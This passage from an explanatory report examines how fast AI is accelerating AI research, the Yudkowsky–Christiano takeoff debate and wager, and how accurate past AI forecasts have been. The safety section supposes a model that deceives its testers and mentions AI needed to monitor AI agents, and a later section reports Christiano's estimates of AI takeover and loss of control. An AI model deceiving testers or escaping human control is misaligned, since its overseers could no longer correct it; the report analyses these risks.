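Naam's estimate implies an L of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply progress about 2.4 times as fast. METR's November report on Anthropic, which came out after both, suggests that AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That corresponds to an L of about 0.4, closer to the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues than to Naam's. But METR's figure comes from one company's benchmark scores, and the full effect may not have appeared yet.

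So although Anthropic's pace has doubled, the acceleration may not be self-sustaining. But change could be enormous even if L stays below 1, since an L of 0.9 would eventually make progress ten times as fast. The speed-up has already been larger than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz says that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who studies AI research automation, had predicted that AI would make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

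### What could hold it back?

L can also fall if something that AI cannot supply runs short, most obviously the computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to final training runs. If thousands of AI researchers had to wait for the same chips, adding more researchers would achieve little. Two of the paper's co-authors earlier tried to measure how easily extra researchers can replace chips, but their results were inconclusive.

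AI may also help with only part of the work, in which case progress would speed up briefly and then slow. Suppose that training has two stages, each costing half the total, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost to 50.5%, which almost doubles efficiency, but improving it further would save very little. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the results easily. Progress could therefore accelerate in coding, mathematics and algorithm design while gains in the rest of the economy are much smaller.

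Kwa, the METR researcher who analysed Anthropic's coding figures, gives some indirect evidence against a strict bottleneck. If a researcher spends half her time coding and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, she could write only twice as much code even if coding took no time. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code as before, so other work cannot be limiting them that strictly unless much of the extra code is worth little.

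Greenblatt expects the loop to become powerful once it can run without people. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, his median estimates were around 2030 or 2031 for the full automation of AI research and around 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job. But he said that if he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect AI that beats all humans on the job to follow, probably within a year. The medians are further apart because they also reflect scenarios with long delays.

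### The paper by 22 researchers

On 28 September 2026, a programme on AI science and policy at the University of Cambridge announced a joint paper by 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Meta vice president Dawn Song. They thought that within two years AI could do most complex AI research projects that take people months, according to 정 (2026) in the Korean news article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*. They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months. This is a lower bar than a self-sustaining acceleration, because a loop with an L of 0.9 would meet it.

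The article's evidence for this forecast is Anthropic's figures on how much code Claude writes and how much research it leads. Extending those trends assumes, as Todd's projection did, that the remaining work is no harder to automate. The paper is stronger evidence of what people inside the companies are prepared to say in public. Its proposals would restrict the companies that employ some of its authors. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, host permanent inspectors from regulators, and scale back or pause their work if they missed safety standards.

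### Why speed matters for safety

The authors want this oversight in place before humans lose control, but a fast enough acceleration would leave little time to build it. Suppose a safety team needs six months to work out why a model deceives its testers and fix the problem. At the usual pace, newer models would be six months more advanced by the time the team finished. If ten years of progress took only one, they would be five years more advanced, and the fix might no longer work on them. Legislatures and courts usually need longer than six months to act.

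Gradual progress would also give more warning, since people could see weaker systems fail before stronger ones could fail in the same way on a larger scale. A sudden rise in ability might skip the stage when mistakes still do little harm. Song told The Wall Street Journal that companies already need AI to monitor the work of AI agents, because people can't do it unaided.

Cunningham and colleagues add that a small technical lead could become a large gap in power if progress sped up enough. A company or government slightly ahead might then find it harder to justify pausing, even if it had noticed a problem.

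Slow progress gives people more than one attempt at making AI safe, but it does not guarantee success. Institutions can watch a problem grow for years and still fail to act, and a method that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones.

### The 2021 debate

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had argued for years about whether powerful AI would arrive with that kind of warning. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human ratings that made ChatGPT possible, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit. In a 2018 essay he forecast a "slow takeoff", which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. Even a slow takeoff would be far faster than the industrial revolution.

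Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the subject in 2021. Yudkowsky expected AI to have a fairly modest effect on the economy until some system crossed a threshold and soon far surpassed people. He pointed to human evolution, since human brains are only a few times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet humans went on to build cities and spacecraft. He also cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, as an example of a new method abruptly overtaking an old one.

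Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of that jump. He asked him whether the arrival of neural networks would stand out on a graph of the quality of chess programs over time. He argued more broadly that big jumps happen mostly where few people have been trying. When a technology is worth billions, many companies work on it, and one of them usually sells a slightly worse version before anyone builds the version that changes the world. Yudkowsky replied, in essence, that investment cannot smooth out the jump caused by a discovery nobody expects.

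### The Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a near-term event for which their theories gave different predictions. They settled on whether an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16% and Christiano at less than 8%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. They bet their reputations but no money.

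In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, scoring 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Neither solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest. Yudkowsky won on the medal, although Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was correct.

Yudkowsky had given the medal at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should afterwards have favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one. When Christiano wrote up the terms in February 2022, he said that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, which is close to the result of doubling the odds.

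The result is better evidence about how fast AI is progressing than about whether that progress is gradual or sudden. DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold in 2024, though they needed up to three days for some problems. So an almost-good-enough version appeared a year before the successful one, as Christiano's theory would predict. But progress was much faster than he had expected. Yudkowsky did not predict this either, since a probability of "more than 16%" is compatible with thinking the result unlikely.

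### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano began his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. He said that no one could calculate this risk with a model and that any figure was a subjective opinion.

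He has nevertheless given several figures. The 2023 figure comes from an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The figures for September and for a sustained acceleration come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The one-year forecasts from November come from Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

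| Date | Event | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around a star | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| September 2026 | catastrophic loss of control | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
| November 2026 | a sustained acceleration of AI progress | about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier |
| November 2026 | superintelligence within a year, if development does not slow down | about one third |
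| November 2026 | loss of control within a year | closer to 10% than to 1% |
| November 2026 | takeover, if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way | about 50% |

Christiano's one-third figure is higher than Erdil's 10–20% for a similar event over *three* years, but it assumes that nobody slows down. He hopes the 50% is much too high for the real world, because he does not expect companies to take the fastest route.

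Much of his case rests on AI's progress in mathematics. He said that AI had brought more progress there during October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he accepted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. He thought heavier investment could make up for this, since automating AI research is a central aim of the leading companies.

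Two other pieces of evidence influenced him. The share of jobs that AI systems completed acceptably on a test of freelance work, with jobs that take people about ten hours, had risen from less than 2% to around 40% in a year. METR's report on Anthropic, published four days before the first lecture, suggested that progress had doubled in speed even after any bottlenecks had taken effect. He said progress couldn't continue at this pace indefinitely, but saw no evidence that it would slow within four years.

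The freelance test is stronger evidence than the October results against the objection that AI is good only at mathematics, because it uses the kinds of jobs people pay freelancers to do. Neither shows that models can choose worthwhile experiments. Christiano said he had low confidence in the data behind his two-thirds estimate, and complained that the companies hold the most important information. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself and called for a slowdown that would constrain OpenAI.

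### Has Christiano changed his mind?

Christiano has changed his mind about timing. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". His explanation of how takeoff would happen is largely unchanged. His 2018 definition of slow takeoff allows the economy to double in four years and then in one, so he never took the term to mean that the process would end slowly. He expected AI to speed up AI research visibly before it surpassed people, and METR's measurements and the hacking incidents of 2026 fit that. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he described the incidents as very small-scale harms that could become irreversible with more powerful systems. Mowshowitz finds the world Christiano describes remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016,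 apart from the dates.

The economic part of Christiano's forecast now looks more doubtful. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, output would not have first doubled over a four-year period. Christiano's own definition would count that as a fast takeoff, and the economy would have looked fairly ordinary until late in the process, much as Yudkowsky expected. Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that soon if development does not slow, so he has not entirely abandoned his old view. But he has accepted that there may be far less visible warning than the years he once expected, and he thinks companies should probably slow down now.

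## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Most groups whose forecasts can now be checked expected slower progress on AI benchmarks than occurred. Several individuals famously predicted faster progress than occurred, especially in how soon machines would replace workers. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, so the record consists of shorter-range forecasts about test scores, company revenue and particular achievements.

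### Grading a probability

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast of the wrong outcome scores close to 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

In 2022, for example, a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the event Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet on. Two systems did so, which gives the superforecasters a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955. Subject specialists gave 8.6% and scored 0.835, still much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by guessing 50%. If no system had succeeded, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

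A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a true probability of 2.3% still happen about one time in 43. The 2025 contest may also have suited machines. It had only one hard problem instead of the usual two, as Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* (2025) points out, and neither system solved that problem.

Averaging the score over many questions therefore makes more sense. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a Metaculus tournament from 2018 and 2019 that collected 2,700 predictions on AI. The average Brier score was 0.146, about what someone would get by assigning a 62% probability to the correct answer every time. That is better than guessing, but many of the questions were still open at that point.

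### The jump on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on the website Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the highest score an AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had published. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025.

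Google published a score of 50.3% from its Minerva model on the day the first forecasts came due. A day later, it would have counted towards the next year's forecast. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports that progress also beat expectations on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, where the best score was about 68% and the forecast was 57.1%. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both tests. Progress was a little faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and a little slower at recognising images altered to fool the system.

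The contest's software partly explains these misses, because it limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Eli Lifland, who took part and later worked on *AI 2027*, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 result was already around their 75th percentile for 2026, so they had given only about a 25% chance of a higher score four years later. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the contest's forecasters did, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

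After this surprise, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much better. The actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, though two questions are too few to prove much skill. According to his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters again gave almost no chance to the actual MMLU score. He had warned in advance that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing models would already give about 74%.

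By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 was solving about 95% of the problems in MATH, so the benchmark stopped being a useful test before the contest ended.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters and specialists who gave such low odds of a gold medal took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the AI outcomes that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

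| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows appear to show the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one achieved. An ideal forecaster would average 50% on such questions, not 100%, because the true result should be above the middle of the forecast as often as below it. Specialists averaged 30% on the three benchmarks and superforecasters 12%, so both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters much more so.

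Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says these rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule would have done badly on MATH, so superforecasters' caution probably hurt them on AI but helped them elsewhere in the tournament.

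Participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of at least 30.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected AI to translate languages as well as a person by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026, and drive a truck by 2027. LLMs were writing essays good enough to worry teachers by early 2023. The translation forecast was closer, though how close depends on the languages and the standard of translation.

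The forecasts for mathematics were much less accurate. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, though mathematicians could take years to confirm it. If November's Riemann proof counts despite Alpöge's guidance, the forecast was about 28 years too late.

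AI Impacts' respondents were not the only people to underestimate AI progress. Todd says he had given a solution by the end of 2027 only a 7% chance. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who expected rapid progress were better at forecasting benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* scored forecasts from 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the typical AI researcher.

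| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
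| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was so accurate partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low and later ones were somewhat too high, so the median was close to the result. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because such scores would suggest that a model was dangerous.

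The revenue forecast had the largest error. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but the forecast would still have been too low with the right one, about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling would have brought it to only $19 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70–87% for the five benchmarks.

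LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, made a larger error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years ahead of the forecast.

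That result is less solid than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while each of the four best earlier models had solved one. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20, and a lucky result becomes more likely when several companies enter models. Still, Todd gives the best score by the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. Chance can hardly explain a score that high if the true rate was near 14%.

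Most LEAP forecasters expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3 hours at the end of 2026, while Todd predicted 6 hours. According to Todd, a model reached 3 hours in April. Three hours is about twice the 93 minutes estimated above for a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success, so the newest models may be more dependable on short tasks than that estimate suggests. On FrontierMath, Todd's forecast was higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026.

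### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, graded its own predictions for 2025 in February 2026 by estimating how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario. If the scenario reached a milestone in two months and the world took four, progress was at half the predicted pace. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion that October. The scenario had a leading company reach $500 billion in June, so on a simple count of months the valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

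AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure is an average across categories of predictions. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but 7 of them concerned computing power and would have dominated the result. AI Futures Project also judged that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions, such as unreliable personal assistants and much more useful coding agents, were on schedule.

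Two of the grades depend on the baseline the authors chose. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory from their model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory they had published, which contained an error. Their estimates of how much AI sped up AI research fell far behind the forecast, mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the start. After the scenario came out, a METR experiment found that early-2025 coding tools had slowed experienced programmers. The AI Futures Project later conceded that this way of scoring was "arguably" too harsh on the scenario.

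At 65% of the original pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that they had moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. That range looks more like two authors' median forecasts for fully automated coding, an earlier milestone.

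Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later. They therefore thought the world would more likely than not lag behind the scenario, so progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace should not have surprised them.

The gap has since narrowed. In October 2026, Todd cited an updated estimate that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. He added that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. By November, the scenario team's newer forecasts also looked too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that METR's report on Anthropic had surprised them less than three months after they made their latest forecasts. They had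 slowed their forecasts too much during 2025, at least on this measure.

### Predictions that ran too fast

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists." He added that it might take ten years, which people often omit when they quote him. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, notes that the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and that the country still had a shortage.

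Those figures show that Hinton's advice was bad. They don't directly test his claim about performance, since a hospital could use software that reads scans better than any doctor and still need radiologists for their other work. But Hinton had assumed that better software would make radiologists unnecessary, and for at least a decade it didn't.

Musk wrote on X in March 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." The Ledger counts this as a miss. He has since announced that superintelligence arrived in November 2026, so even by his own account the forecast was about 11 months too early. It is hard to grade as a probability because "probably" could mean 55%, which would give a Brier score of 0.30, or 95%, which would give 0.90.

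On 10 March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He did not say whose code he meant. The Ledger marks the 90% prediction as missed, which is clearly right for the software industry as a whole.

Anthropic itself came closer to Amodei's forecast of 90% for September 2025. Observer reports that Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later figure of more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, which could still be below 90%. The forecast was early but not absurd, since it had nearly come true at one company by that May. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI would handle most software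 engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, or by January 2027 at the latest.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The Ledger counts this as a miss too. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. But the site collects the predictions it considers loudest, and bold claims that fail are memorable, so this score is weak evidence of how accurate company leaders usually are. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months.

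The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months in each edition and grades all of them in the following one. According to State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half.

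The report's predictions are deliberately about unlikely events, so a low hit rate does not necessarily mean bad forecasting. It gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether the predictions were overconfident. Its authors also grade their own predictions, which matters most for partial hits. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses.

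Many of the failed predictions got the direction right but not the date. In 2023, for instance, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this took longer. In an earlier analysis, the predictions made from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics.

Grades for *Situational Awareness* are similarly mixed. In that June 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) judges three of its major predictions to be on track, two open and two too early to grade. The one clear miss was the prediction that openly released models would fade.

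### Does the world change more slowly than the benchmarks?

These results suggest that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate its effects on the world. Epoch AI quotes Patel making a similar claim, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect.

The first half holds for most of the groups above, though less so for people who already expected fast progress. AI Digest's respondents were close on FrontierMath but overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* also overestimated SWE-bench Verified, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. In Steinhardt's contest, expectations were too high for some skills and too low for others in the same year.

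Hinton expected too much too soon of AI in radiology, as Altman did of AI agents, but forecasts of AI revenue have been too low. AI Digest's respondents, who were unusually optimistic about AI, still underestimated revenue by nearly half. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Use at work also grew faster than expected. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most LEAP forecasters had predicted 4%. Todd says most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

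Comparing forecasts about tests with forecasts about the world also partly means comparing two kinds of forecast. Most of the underestimates are median answers from groups asked for numerical estimates, whereas the best-known overestimates come from individuals arguing a case in public. A median doesn't reflect extreme views, and speeches that predict ordinary progress rarely make the news.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how much people would use and pay for AI, while those making the boldest predictions have overestimated how soon it would eliminate whole jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slow, which would explain why those jobs have lasted, but not why revenue grew so fast.

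### What a good record says about AGI dates

AI Digest's survey gives the most direct test of whether forecasters' accuracy on recent progress can help us choose between their dates for AGI. On the benchmarks related to AI research, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had a mean score of +0.059, where higher is better. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

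Forecasters can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, and Erdil, who argued in 2025 that it was decades away. They differed mainly over whether high scores showed that a system was close to doing real jobs, so even a perfect forecast of next year's FrontierMath score would not have settled their disagreement.

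The questions that have resolved are also not fully independent. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all involved language models improving faster than expected. Someone who was right about that one development would have done well on all four, so a good record on them isn't strong evidence of skill at forecasting AI in general.

People can also do well on short-term forecasts by extending trends, as the simple trend rule showed in the tournament. A date for AGI depends more on whether the trends continue for years and whether models overcome weaknesses that current tests barely measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can check their calibration on AGI itself. The review describes applying the lessons of such tournaments to more distant questions as an open problem.

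Accurate forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament didn't share a view of long-term danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With only 38 resolved questions, however, the test could have missed a real connection. If chance determined much of each person's accuracy score, the observed correlation would be weaker than the true correlation with skill. The usual formula is r_observed = r_true × √R, where R is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If R were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.15. Most of the 38 questions were also not about AI, so they may not have measured the kind of skill that matters for judging AI's risks.

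More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

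## What does the public expect?

Many Americans say that AI as capable as a person already exists or will arrive within a few years. But when asked about particular tasks and products, the public sample of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel mostly expects slower progress than the experts do. Educated members of the public did badly in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, so the public's dates are weak evidence about the technology, though better evidence of what people imagine "human-level AI" to be.

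### Polls that ask for a date

Most polls on AI ask whether people are worried, and few ask when they expect it to reach a given level. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published one of the more detailed polls in October 2025. The poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), first described "expert-level AI" as systems that pursue complex goals independently and match skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. Its examples include doing original research without guidance, treating patients as well as specialists and carrying out business plans that run for years. It defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best people at virtually all mental tasks. Respondents could answer "already exists", "never" or "not sure", or choose one of five periods ranging from "1-2 years" to "more than 20 years".

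Public First, a British research company, asked more loosely when an AI, "either a computer program or a robot", was likely to be developed "that is as smart as a human" (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, *What does the public think about AI?*, 2024). The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to possible machine minds, collected 3,500 responses in 2021 and 2023 for its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys. It asked about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering. Such an AI need not be good at any job, so the AIMS result is not really a forecast of AGI.

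| Poll of US adults | Date | Sample | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 8–19 March 2023 | 2,052, online | AI as smart as a human | 56% by the end of the 2030s |
| AIMS | 2023 | part of the 3,500 | sentient AI | median of five years |
| Public First | published May 2024 | nationally representative | AI as smart as a human | 55% by the end of the 2030s |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000, online | expert-level AI | 49% within two years |
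| Future of Life Institute | same poll | same sample | superhuman AI | 49% within five years |

Some of these results are easy to misquote. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the 49% who expected expert-level AI within two years a majority, though it is just under half. Public First's first report, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), contradicts itself. Its summary puts the typical answer between 2023 and 2029 and says 28% thought human-level AI already existed, while the main text gives 2030–2039 and 21%. The later date fits better with the 56% in the table, because the earlier one would leave at most 6% of people choosing the 2030s.

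### Early dates for human-level AI, late dates for tasks

In spring 2026, LEAP's public sample expected AI to reliably do eight-hour software tasks in 2037, later than LEAP's experts did. Yet such tasks are only a small part of what the Future of Life Institute's definition of expert-level AI requires. The public's date also looks late because, according to Todd, a model could already do three-hour tasks with 80% success that April. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in about six months, although "reliably" may require a success rate above 80%.

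The public's caution goes beyond programming. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI data, compares the public with experts on 68 LEAP forecasts. On questions about capability, their views matched only 9% of the time. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases, or about 65% of the total. For example, the public expected AI to assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030, while experts expected 18%. (The report's highlights give the experts' figure as 80%, which its text contradicts.) Individual answers overlapped a good deal, with experts only 16% more likely than the public to give the faster forecast.

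The public gave a higher probability than the experts that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. After the Riemann proof, the public's forecast looks like the better one. But people who have no idea how likely something is often choose a number near the middle of the scale, and such guesses would look like foresight whenever an unlikely event happens.

One reason for the early dates in the other polls is that many people think human-level AI is already here. In Public First's 2024 poll, 28% said so. They seem to be included in the 55% who gave a date before 2040. If so, they make up about half of that group, and only 27% of the sample expected human-level AI to arrive between 2024 and 2039. That is 37.5% of the people who did not say it was already here. The rest gave a later date, said it would never happen or did not know.

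People's forecasts also depend on what they count as being as smart as a human. When Public First asked in 2023 what an AI would have to do to qualify, the most common answer, chosen by 47%, was to hold a conversation with a person, which ChatGPT had already been doing for four months. Loose definitions can also lead to later forecasts. In 2024, more than 40% said an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, and someone who believes this could reasonably expect it to take centuries.

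The Future of Life Institute's definition is far more demanding, so it can't explain why 49% expected expert-level AI within two years. The answer options may have raised that figure. Apart from "never" and "not sure", there were six options. Four were within ten years, including two within two years ("already exists" and "1-2 years"). People choosing among the six at random would pick one of those two a third of the time, so random answers could explain some of the 49%, but not all of it. The form of the question also changed the dates AI researchers gave in the AI Impacts surveys.

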